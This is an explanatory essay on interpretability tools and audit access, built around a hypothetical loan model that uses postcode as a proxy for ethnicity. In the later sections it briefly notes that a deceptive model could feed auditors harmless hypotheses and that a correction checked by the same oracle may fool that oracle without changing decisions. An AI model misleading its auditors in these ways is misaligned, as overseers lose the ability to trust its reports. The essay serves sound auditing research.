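# How much human guidance interpretability tools need, and how far users should open a black-box model

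## What it means to guide a tool and to open a model

Interpretability is the study of what machine-learning models have learned and why they behave as they do. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers design a training process that automatically adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces and almost never understand them.

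People can call a model a black box because its workings are hard to understand or because they cannot access them. A developer may be able to print out every weight and still have no idea why the model refused a particular customer. An outside inspector often cannot see the weights at all, because the company only lets her send inputs and see outputs. Better tools can make a network easier to understand, but the inspector would still need the company's permission to look inside it.

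*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation that looks for risks and improves transparency by checking models and methods against stated requirements. Some of the faults an audit looks for produce wrong answers, but others are harder to find because the model's answers are right. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs, and another that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Both looked accurate until someone checked what they relied on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models can give the same output for every input while one computes its answers from robust evidence and the other from a brittle shortcut.

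A hypothetical lender takes an existing language model and trains it further on past loan files. The model reads an application as text (income, debts, job history, postcode) and writes an approval or a refusal with a one-line reason. The form doesn't ask for ethnicity. But ethnicity and address are correlated in the lender's city, and past loan officers turned down some neighbourhoods more often than the residents' finances warranted, so the model has learned to use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. Its one-line reasons mention short job histories and high debts. Two auditors examine the model. One suspects the postcode from the start. Her colleague has no particular suspicion and has simply been asked to find out whether anything is wrong.

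### Who directs the search

A person guides an explanation tool by choosing the question, the examples, the concept or the next step. At one end, the person specifies everything. The auditor who suspects postcode names it, and the tool checks it. In the middle, the tool offers options and the person chooses. For example, it might list the twenty internal patterns most active on refused applications, and the auditor decides which to investigate. At the other end, the tool runs alone. The fullest version is an investigator agent, a language model that conducts the audit itself, choosing and using other tools without a person directing each step, and then writes a report. Formal schemes divide guidance more finely, and the boundaries are soft because even an investigator agent works on a model, a dataset and a budget that someone chose.

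Of the two auditors, she is doing guided exploration, a search that begins from a hypothesis or concept the user already has. He is doing open-ended exploration, which begins with no hypothesis, so what to look at comes from the tool or the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Position* by whether the concept is an input to the tool, as it is for her, or has to be an output, as it does for him. They add that an "unknown" concept need not be an unfamiliar one. He knows what ethnicity is and that lenders have discriminated by it, but he could not have said beforehand that it is the answer to his question about this model.

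Sharkey and colleagues find a matching split among research methods. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it, while in reverse engineering they first take the network apart and then try to work out what each part does.

Having a hypothesis is separate from directing the tool. The auditor who has a suspicion could leave an investigator agent to test it, and her colleague could specify every step of a standard checklist without suspecting anything. While testing postcodes, the first auditor might also come across a pattern that responds to applicants' first names. If she sees why it matters, she has made a serendipitous finding, meaning a discovery that the searcher was not looking for but recognised as useful.

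### How much of the model the user sees

Depth of access runs from outputs alone, through explanations of single outputs, to features and circuits inside the network.

With outputs alone, the evidence is a finite set of pairs, each an input $x$ and the model's answer $f(x)$. The suspecting auditor can still write pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and compare the decisions. Neighbourhoods also differ in house prices and local unemployment, which the lender may claim as legitimate grounds, so she picks areas that match on those but differ in who lives there. If refusals still differ, she has a strong case without opening the model. If they don't, she has ruled out a difference only for the postcodes she tried.

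Her colleague, with the same access, would probably start by comparing approval rates across ethnic groups, if he can get the data. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests of non-discrimination and still have biased reasoning. The loan model could do so if it also favoured long tenancies and people in the marked-down neighbourhoods tended to stay put. Approval rates could then be equal across the groups, but the model would still refuse newcomers to those neighbourhoods.

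An explanation of a single output describes what seems to have driven one decision. The usual kind is input attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input pushed the answer one way or the other. The tool either alters parts of the input and measures how the answer changes, or calculates the answer's sensitivity to them. The user supplies the decision to explain. For a refused applicant, the postcode might rank near the top. The auditor reads this as confirming her suspicion. Her colleague may read it as the model accounting for local default rates, because attribution ranks the inputs without showing how the model used them. The one-line reason on the refusal letter also explains a single output, but it is less reliable because the text need not match the computation.

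Anything deeper starts from activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. When the loan model reads an application, every layer produces a long list of activations for each fragment of text. To collect them, a person needs an input to run and permission to record them. The raw numbers are nearly useless to a reader.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to occur with a recognisable concept. Researchers look for patterns spread over many units because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which changing the feature must also change the related behaviour. Features can be found in several ways, which require quite different things of the user.

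**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept the user has specified. The simplest version learns one weight for each activation, adds up the weighted values and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a threshold. To train a probe, the user must supply inputs labelled as having or lacking the concept.

Probing is a natural choice for the auditor who suspects discrimination, though the lender may hold no ethnicity data to label with. A more serious problem is that her probe would almost certainly find ethnicity whether or not the model discriminates. The form includes postcode, which predicts ethnicity in this city, so ethnicity can be recovered from any activations that carry the postcode. Sharkey and colleagues state the general rule that a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model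 uses it. Her colleague has no concept to label and so cannot start probing.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained without labels to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a usually much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild the original from $z$. In one common form, which Peng and colleagues set out, training minimises

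$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version. The left-hand term punishes bad copies, the right-hand term punishes having too much switched on, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The user supplies a large body of text to run through the model but doesn't specify any concepts. The resulting features are unnamed. To name one, someone has to read the texts where it is strong and say what they share. There are far too many features for people to do this, so researchers usually have a language model name each feature from texts where it is strong and texts where it is weak. They can then check the name by testing how well it predicts where the feature appears.

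This suits an auditor who has no specific suspicion to test. One of the features he gets back might activate strongly on applications from certain districts. Its name will affect how closely he looks at it. He will soon move on from "inner-city addresses" but will examine "neighbourhoods with a large minority population", though both names could fit the same examples. Even when an SAE uses no labels, a person still has to decide which features a loan model should be allowed to use.

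**Activation oracles.** An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations alongside ordinary text and answers questions about them in prose. The user supplies a question and the activations from an input they choose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model was working under, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after a passage. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the method leaves the examined model unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues also applied their oracles, without retraining them, to further-trained versions of the original model, and the loan model is such a version.

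Both auditors can use an oracle on the same refused application. She asks whether the model is treating the applicant as a member of a minority, while he asks what the model has taken into account about this person. Her question is easier to answer, but it is leading. He may get an answer that is true but useless to him, such as that the text is a loan application.

A **circuit** is a set of connected model components that together carry out a task. To find one, the user normally supplies the task and a dataset that exercises it, often as matched inputs that differ only in the respect of interest. The tool copies activations from the run on one input into the run on the other, one component at a time, and keeps the components whose replacement changes the answer. People then have to guess what each remaining component does and design an experiment to test the guess. Sharkey and colleagues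 describe this stage as the least formulaic.

The auditor with a suspicion already has her matched applications. With luck, she finds a path from the postcode, through some internal grouping of neighbourhoods, to the refusal. Her colleague could define the task as "refuse a loan" and pair approved files with refused ones, but those files differ in a dozen ways, and the circuit would mix those differences together. He could instead use what Barez and colleagues call query-level circuit discovery, which traces how features combine to produce the answer to one particular input. For that, he needs a single puzzling refusal and an already trained tool for splitting activations into features.

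Either of them can then try activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. If suppressing the neighbourhood feature turns refusals into approvals without changing other decisions, that is evidence that the model was using the feature, and a probe alone could not have provided that evidence.

### Permission to look

How much of a model a person sees can differ from how much of it a tool uses. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. A loan officer might see a one-sentence explanation that took full white-box access to compute. An auditor who has all the model's weights may still prefer to test it by submitting paired applications.

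Casper and colleagues classify the kinds of access a user can have to a model. Black-box access allows a user to design inputs, submit them and analyse the results. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each output. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the ability to train the model further. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. For the loan model, this could be the fastest way to find the pattern, since a table of past refusals by postcode would show it before anyone opened the network. Someone would still have to check whether the model had learned the pattern, because the table would show only what it could have learned.

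In practice, outsiders mostly get black-box access, the lowest level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators to it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, makes black-box access the minimum an auditor should have, partly because querying a system repeatedly is easy and the answers are faithful to how it would behave in use. An auditor who queries the loan model sees its actual decisions, whereas its one-line reasons can be wrong about the model.

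### Who would use such tools

Sharkey and colleagues argue for interactive tools in section 3.7 of their review. They reason that understanding a network and controlling it go together, so anyone who can read a model's internal representations could also begin to adjust them. They name three audiences for these tools. Engineers who build and test AI systems have an interest in seeing and handling the internals. Auditors with a policy remit, who now rely on testing a network's behaviour, could examine it directly and so have a better chance of finding unlikely but very damaging errors. End users could better judge how far to trust an answer. For them, Sharkey and colleagues cite a proposed dashboard that would show, during a chat, which internal features are influencing the replies and warn if a safety-relevant one becomes active. They also imagine controls that people manipulate directly,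 alongside the text box.

These audiences would want different things from the loan model. The lender's engineers have the weights and plenty of time, and they can retrain the model. Outside auditors need a finding they can defend when the lender disputes it. A refused applicant wants to know about one decision and will not read a diagram of the model's circuits.

The review presents all this as potential, and the argument about auditors leaves out a condition. Direct examination helps with rare errors only if the auditor knows what to examine or the tool can pick out the right thing from thousands of others. The auditor who already suspects a problem knows where to look, but she may get all she needs from paired applications without opening the model. Her colleague, who has no such suspicion, depends entirely on the tool to find it.

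So there are two questions to answer with evidence. When does a search find more if it starts from a person's hypothesis than if it starts without one? And when does an auditor learn something by looking inside a model that they would have missed by putting the same effort into watching its behaviour?

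## The arguments for guided search, open-ended search and deeper access

Software designers were arguing about whether the person or the program should lead long before anyone built tools for looking inside today's language models. In the 1990s, some wanted agents that would watch users and act for them, while others wanted better controls that users could operate themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research, Horvitz argued for combining automation with direct control and gave a rule for when the program should take the initiative.

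### When a program should act, ask or wait

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct. Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let $p$ be the probability that she wants the service, $b$ what she gains if the program acts when she wants it to, and $c$ what she loses if it acts when she doesn't. (Horvitz starts from four utilities, one for each combination of acting or waiting and wanted or unwanted. Here $b$ and $c$ are the differences between them.) Acting beats waiting when $pb > (1-p)c$, which gives a threshold:

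$$p^* = \frac{c}{b + c}$$

Asking the user is a third option. An unwanted question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the service would rather the program act without asking. So there are two thresholds for the probability that she wants the service, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting. Suppose, for illustration, that the right choice between acting and waiting scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0, while a question scores 0.8 if she wants the service and 0.7 if she doesn't. The program should then wait below about 27%, ask between 27% and 78%, and act above 78%. These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when she is absorbed in something else, and that doing nothing is worse when she is in a hurry.

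The same rule could govern a feature browser, a program for looking through the features a sparse autoencoder has found in a model. Suppose the auditor who suspects the lender of using postcodes has opened three features that respond to districts. The browser could open a fourth, offer to open it, or do nothing. Some of Horvitz's twelve principles also carry over easily. He preferred a program that does less but gets it right, so LookOut showed a whole week of the calendar when it couldn't identify the day. A browser that can't identify which feature matters could likewise show a group of similar ones.

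The estimate of $p$ is much harder to carry over. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from what the user did. Nobody has a comparable set of audits labelled with what the auditor should have looked at. A browser could learn from an auditor's clicks, but it would get better at showing her the kind of thing she already opens. She would also have no way of noticing a feature the browser never showed her, whereas a LookOut user could see an unwanted calendar and close it.

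Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) later described the core challenge as reaching a mutual understanding of the joint task. The auditor who suspects something can at least tell the browser what she is after, but her colleague with no suspicion can tell it very little.

### Orienting, directing and prescribing

Researchers in visual analytics, which combines automated analysis with interactive charts, have worked out how much help a program can give. *Characterizing Guidance in Visual Analytics* (Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues, 2017) uses "guidance" to mean help that a program gives a person. "Assistance" is a clearer word for that here, because a person can also guide a tool. The paper starts from what the user doesn't know, which may be how to reach the result she wants ("path unknown") or what result to look for ("target unknown").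 The auditor with a suspicion mostly has the first problem, and her colleague has the second.

They describe three degrees of assistance. In orienting, the lightest, the program adds cues but leaves the choice to the user. An orienting feature browser might map all the features with similar ones close together, colour them by how active they are on refused applications, and mark those the auditor has already opened.

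Directing means offering users a ranked or preselected set of options. The browser might list the features whose activity differs most between approved and refused applications, with a preview of the texts that activate each one.

With prescribing, the program chooses the steps and shows them as it goes. It might open a feature, display the applications where that feature is strongest, suppress it, report which decisions changed and move on to the next feature. The auditor could interrupt or go back. Ceneda and colleagues say that restricting people in this way makes the analysis easier for occasional users, keeps analysts from getting sidetracked, and holds everyone to an agreed procedure so that others can compare or reproduce the results. That last benefit might matter most to an outside auditor whose finding the lender is going to dispute.

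The auditor who suspects the postcode could manage with orienting, because she can search the map for districts. Her colleague would face thousands of points with no reason to start at any of them, so he would probably want a ranked list. But whoever wrote the ranking has decided what counts as interesting. A list sorted by the difference between approved and refused files would probably start with income and debt, which ought to differ, and the postcode might be three hundred places down.

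Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, want users to keep control, meaning they can revise or reject the program's help. This protects the colleague only against suggestions he can recognise as bad, so it doesn't help when a ranking leaves out something he doesn't know about.

Ceneda and colleagues thought full automation was only of theoretical interest, and their definition of guidance leaves the reasoning to the user. Investigator agents have since come close to full automation, and an agent that writes its own report also does much of the reasoning. Ceneda and colleagues also recommend adjusting the degree of assistance during a session, giving more to a user who is lost and less to one who feels restricted. This is sensible, but an auditor can be on the wrong track without feeling lost.

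### What serendipity requires

Open-ended search is attractive because it may turn up something nobody thought to ask about. Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*, reviewed theories of how this happens and distilled them into six phases. Someone perceives a chance event, pays attention to a detail of it, and becomes interested enough to shift focus. They then explain the event, connect the explanation to a problem it could solve (the "bridge"), and judge the result valuable. The process can return to earlier phases, and all of it depends on chance and what Louis Pasteur called a prepared mind.

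Their main example is the Post-it note. Spencer Silver, a chemist at 3M, put too much of one ingredient into an adhesive and got something that stuck but peeled off easily. He thought it was remarkable and gave seminars about it, without knowing what it was for. Art Fry, whose job at 3M was finding new products, went to one of them and later remembered the adhesive when he wanted a bookmark that wouldn't fall out of his choir book. Some time after that, he wrote a question on a piece of the bookmark and stuck it on a report. His supervisor wrote the answer on the same piece, and Fry realised that he had invented a sticky note.

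The first-name feature would be a similar find if the auditor came across it while testing postcodes. A tool can supply several of the conditions for such a find. It can make the feature visible by showing her more than she asked for, draw her attention to features that behave oddly, and add some chance by mixing a few randomly chosen features into her results. It can also help explain the feature by changing the names on otherwise identical applications and recording the resulting decisions.

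The bridge depends on knowledge from outside the model. The auditor has to know that first names are a clue to ethnicity and that this matters in lending. Corneli and colleagues mention Eugene Semmer, who noticed and briefly explained the effects of the penicillin mould nearly 60 years before Alexander Fleming, but never connected them to the treatment of disease. A feature browser could leave an auditor in Semmer's position, with an accurate description of the first-name feature and no idea that she should report it. Interest and valuation also need outside knowledge, because both depend on knowing what the audit is for.

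Pek van Andel, whom Corneli and colleagues quote, thought the prepared observer had to be a person. He argued that a programmer can at most have the computer alert someone when the unforeseen happens, and that person must then work out what it means. Corneli and colleagues agree that nobody can produce serendipity on demand, but they think good design can raise a system's potential for it without a human in the loop. Language models have strengthened their case, because an investigator agent trained on a great deal of text about names, ethnicity and lending could plausibly make the connection itself. People still have to decide, through law and policy, whether the lender may use the information.

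Serendipity is also a weaker argument for open-ended search than it looks. The auditor who finds the first-name feature is running a guided search for something else. Her colleague is looking for any fault, so finding one is closer to what Corneli and colleagues call pseudoserendipity, in which an accident leads to something the searcher already wanted. They also reject the idea that discovery needs a completely open mind, since past experience is what makes an event surprising.

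The evidence for the theory is also thin. Its usual examples are successes such as penicillin, Velcro and Post-it notes, which don't show how many odd results turned out to be worthless. Corneli and colleagues hope that such systems will make more and better discoveries, but they describe this as speculation. Judging whether an auditor should follow up odd features requires knowing how many of them are false alarms.

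### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, an autoencoder has split the loan model's activations into 10,000 features, 10 of which are relevant to a real problem. A statistical test flags 80% of the relevant features (the test's power) and 5% of the rest (its false-positive rate).

The auditor with no suspicion tests every feature. He can expect to flag $10 \times 0.80 = 8$ real features and $9{,}990 \times 0.05 \approx 500$ false ones, so about 1.6% of the flagged features are real. Fekete and colleagues call the time and effort of assessing an output verification cost. At five minutes per feature, he would need about 42 hours to read them all. If he has a fresh set of applications, he can retest the flagged features before reading any, which would leave about 6 real features and 25 false ones.

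The auditor with a suspicion writes down 20 hypotheses instead. There is a 30% chance that one of them is correct, so she finds the problem $0.30 \times 0.80 = 24\%$ of the time. She also gets about one false alarm.

| Search | Real features flagged | False alarms | Reading time | Chance of flagging the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, one test | 8 | 500 | 42 hours | Nearly certain |
| Open, second test on fresh data | 6 | 25 | 2.6 hours | Nearly certain |
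| Guided list of 20 | 0.24 on average | 1 | About 6 minutes | 24% |

The open search is nearly certain to flag the problem if the test succeeds or fails independently on each of the ten real features. But if the ten are so alike that the test detects all of them or none, the search flags the problem 80% of the time after one test and 64% after two.

Each test multiplies the odds that a flagged item is real by $0.80 / 0.05 = 16$. Before any test, a feature picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being real, while a hypothesis from the guided list has a 1.5% chance, which is 15 times higher. Her prior knowledge therefore raises the odds about as much as one test does. After one test, about 20% of the items she flags are real. Her colleague needs two tests to reach the same figure.

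On these numbers, an auditor with fresh data and a free afternoon should use open-ended search. Without fresh data, the choice depends on how long he has. In one hour he can read 12 of the 508 flagged features, which gives him about a one in six chance of reaching a real one, so the guided list does better. Open-ended search does as well after roughly 85 minutes. He also needs far less than the full 42 hours if a single real feature is enough to expose the problem, because on average he would reach the first one in a little under five hours. Horvitz's threshold gives a similar figure. With a 1.6% chance that the next feature is real and five minutes lost if it isn't, he should keep reading only if a real one is worth more than about five hours of his time.

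The guided search depends on what is on the list. An expert who has seen many lending models might have a 90% chance of including the problem, so she would find it 72% of the time overall. With the original list, if she finds nothing, there is a 92% chance that the problem was never on it, so she would be wrong to tell the lender that the model is clean.

The second test could also remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. It removes flukes, which rarely happen twice, but it won't remove a feature that tracks something real and legitimate, such as local unemployment, because that will show up in the fresh data too. If half of the false alarms are like this, about 262 false alarms would remain in all, and the reading would take about 22 hours.

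Autoencoders may be better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, as Peng and colleagues argue, but the open search also depends on this one having a feature for the problem. If it has none, he could read for 42 hours and find nothing. If it has only one real feature, that feature passes both tests 64% of the time and is mixed with 25 false ones. If he then recognises only half of the real features he reads, his chance of finding the problem falls to 32%, not far above her 24%. She is less likely to overlook hers because she named it beforehand. People exploring data also mistake chance patterns for findings, and experimenters have measured how often.

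The guided list takes minutes to check once someone has written it, so it makes sense to start with it in almost all of these cases. The open search is for finding problems that aren't on the list, and it is much more useful to an auditor who has held back some data.

### How far to open the model

Finding the 10,000 features required access to the model's internals. Deeper access gives an auditor more places to find faults, but also more false alarms. People disagree about how much of the internals an auditor should see, and in what form.

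Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with white-box access, which includes the model's weights, can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the answer, while a black-box auditor has to find them by trial and error. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it normally doesn't show, and examine how it reaches its answers. Developers worry about theft and leaks, and Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce those risks. Their basic argument is hard to fault, because a white-box auditor can do everything a black-box auditor can and, with unlimited time, would learn at least as much.

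But auditors have limited time. If the first auditor spends a day on activations, she can't spend it writing paired applications, which might have settled the matter. Casper and colleagues could fairly reply that this is a reason for longer audits. Even so, some of the clearest benefits on their list don't require anyone to understand the model. Searching for damaging inputs with the help of the weights is largely mechanical, and so is further training. One can therefore accept their whole case for access and still doubt that an interpretability tool would help. Testing whether it does requires giving auditors the same number of hours with and without the tool.

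In 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed a different approach, agentic interpretability, in which the model explains itself in a dialogue and adapts its explanations to what the user already understands. This is close to the mutual understanding that Horvitz wanted, and it could suit the auditor who has no suspicion. Without knowing what a feature is, he could ask the loan model what separates two similar applicants, tell it that he didn't follow the answer, and ask again.

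The obvious objection is that he would be relying on the loan model's account of itself. That account is just another output, and the model's one-line reasons already attribute refusals to short job histories when the postcode caused them. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive. A model can also be wrong about itself without being deceptive. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 research agenda by Barez, cites several studies in which models' written reasoning didn't match the computation behind their answers. But it also cites a result in which models trained to explain their own computations did better than separate models trained to explain them.

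So the dialogue is poor evidence, but it may still be useful for generating hypotheses. If talking to the model raised the chance that the list of 20 contains the problem from 30% to 50%, the guided search would succeed 40% of the time instead of 24%. The test would rule out most of the model's wrong suggestions. This works only if the model is cooperative, because a deceptive one could fill the list with harmless suggestions.

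Barez wants experts in other fields to question and correct a model without understanding its internals. In his running example, a doctor using a diagnostic model asks which factors lay behind its recommendation about surgery. An activation oracle answers in medical terms that the patient's heart condition and age mattered most and that hair colour also played a part. The doctor says hair colour shouldn't matter. An agent then chooses a method, changes the model's weights so that the correction is permanent, and checks the result. The tools need full white-box access to the model, but the doctor only has to discuss medicine.

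Some research supports sparing users the details of a model. Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) prefer interfaces where the user works on familiar data, for instance by moving an item on a chart, and the program translates the action into a change to the model. Their paper, *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, cites earlier research suggesting that sliders and number boxes tied to a model's parameters can overwhelm people.

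Barez also has a good standard for explanations. He would measure whether they help experts catch the model's errors and whether they lead experts to reject correct answers. He would compare these experts with others who work without help and others who read the model's own written reasoning. But the agenda is a proposal and has no results yet.

The most serious problem with Barez's plan is that the doctor has no independent way to tell a true account of the model from a plausible one. Checking the model after a correction doesn't fully solve this. In one version of the method, the system adjusts the model until the oracle answers "no" when asked whether hair colour is influencing the decision, then checks the correction by asking the same oracle the same question. The adjustment may have changed what the oracle can detect without changing the model's decisions. Barez proposes other checks,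 including tests on varied patients and a search for substitutes, such as date of birth in a model that has stopped using age. These are more convincing, and they mostly need only inputs and outputs.

The correction itself can be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation is that the model ignored the flight and so overlooked jet lag, and the proposed fix is to adjust the relevant features for similar cases in future. But jet lag doesn't make people breathless. Long flights raise the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which causes breathlessness and can be fatal. An alert doctor would catch this, but a tired one might accept a fluent explanation, and because corrections in Barez's scheme are meant to be permanent, her mistake would affect later patients too. Barez acknowledges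 that corrections can interact badly, that experts have blind spots and that users may trust the system too much.

Similarly, a loan officer using the same system could tell it to ignore postcodes and get a truthful report that it now does, but the model could still refuse the same people because they hadn't lived at their address for long.

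## Experiments on how much of a model to show people

Researchers can test how much of a model someone like a loan officer should see. They give all participants the same model and predictions and change only what appears on the screen. Then they measure what participants understand, how closely they follow the model's predictions and whether they catch its mistakes. Two teams did this around 2018 with linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight, called a coefficient, and add up the results. A linear model's whole computation fits on a screen, so the researchers could show all of it or none of it.

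### Explaining an admissions algorithm

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied how a university could explain automated admissions decisions to people without technical training. They invented 100 applicants to match a public university's published statistics. Two of the researchers sorted these applicants by hand into strong accept, weak accept, weak reject and strong reject. The team then fitted a linear model to those decisions, using fifteen attributes of each applicant, such as grades and test scores.

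The team then recruited people online, 199 of whom passed an attention check, and assigned them at random to five groups. Two groups saw a white-box explanation, a bar chart showing how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision. Two others saw only the applicants' attributes and the decisions. Within each pair, one group could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, while the other could only look through a fixed set of applicants. The fifth group, a control, got a plain list of the attributes.

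Everyone answered twelve questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, because anyone could guess that better grades help without understanding the algorithm. The paper's regression results imply these averages:

| What people saw | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
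|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

On these averages, letting people change the inputs added about 1.6 correct answers, and showing them the model's workings added about 0.7. Cheng and colleagues report larger gains of 2.1 and 1.1, but their baseline seems to mix the control group with the static black-box group. The static black-box explanation did not significantly improve on the plain list.

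People who could experiment with a hidden algorithm got about one more question right than people who could see its workings but couldn't change anything. The standard errors are about half a question, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, the group that experimented did at least as well, using roughly the same method as the auditor who tests the lender she suspects with paired applications.

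Compared with the control group, all four explanations produced between 0.4 and 0.5 extra correct answers per extra minute. People chose how long to take, so the interactive versions may have helped mainly by getting them to work for longer. That benefits someone with time to spare, but the experiment can't show which version would work best if everyone had ten minutes.

White-box explanations improved people's scores without making them feel that they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. A designer who only asked users whether they understood would have missed the improvement.

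Trust hardly changed. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however it worked. Trust should not necessarily have risen, since understanding a bad algorithm ought to lower trust in it. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's trust was justified.

Designers have been slow to make explanations interactive, despite the advantage of doing so. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, cites earlier reviews in which static explanations are still more common.

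### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

Cheng and colleagues measured whether people could predict the algorithm's output, but not whether they could tell when it was wrong, which is closer to what an auditor does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with about 3,800 people in total, that tested both.

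Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some people the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight facts. Half of each group saw the coefficients and half saw only the predicted price. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions agreed on nearly every apartment in the test. A separate group estimated the prices without a model.

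After practising on ten apartments, the participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. The first guess measured whether they could simulate the model. The distance between its prediction and their final estimate measured how much they relied on it.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model's coefficients simulated it much better than anyone else did. The paper's test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations of individual participants' scores over the other three groups that had a model. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw none. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern with 1,000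 participants. The more operations it took to run a model, the less accurately people worked out its answer, or how that answer would change if an input changed.

Understanding the simple model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw its two coefficients followed it no more closely than others followed an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. People with a model priced apartments more accurately than people without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's answer.

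The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was therefore plainly much too high, even though the researchers had made the apartment up and it had no true price. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't.

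The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients didn't significantly change how far people moved from the model's prediction, but it made their estimates of the sale price less accurate. The group with no model did best on this apartment.

The next three experiments tested possible explanations. The effect sizes in this table are for the apartment with three bathrooms. They are approximate and, as before, converted from the paper's test statistics.

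| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | 0.2 standard deviations worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.3 worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | 0.4 worse without the warning, no difference with it |

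Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why people missed the model's mistakes. One was information overload, meaning that people busy with the coefficients fail to notice that an apartment is odd. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-input model's coefficients could guess its predictions fairly well, so when it overpriced an apartment, the guess on their screen was probably far too high.

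In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step, and people who saw the coefficients still did worse, so anchoring on their own guesses can't fully explain the effect. The researchers also showed some participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the message corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer hindered them.

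This supports the overload account, though "distraction" seems a better word than "overload", because the fourth experiment used only the two-input model and the display contained just two coefficients and a constant. People did not follow the visible model more closely on ordinary apartments, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they found the prediction more convincing once they could see where it came from.

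The warning's effect is also less certain than the table suggests. The fourth experiment included a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Even with the warning, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected it slightly less than people who didn't, by about 0.16 standard deviations. That difference could easily be chance, but the warning may also have reduced a real effect without removing it.

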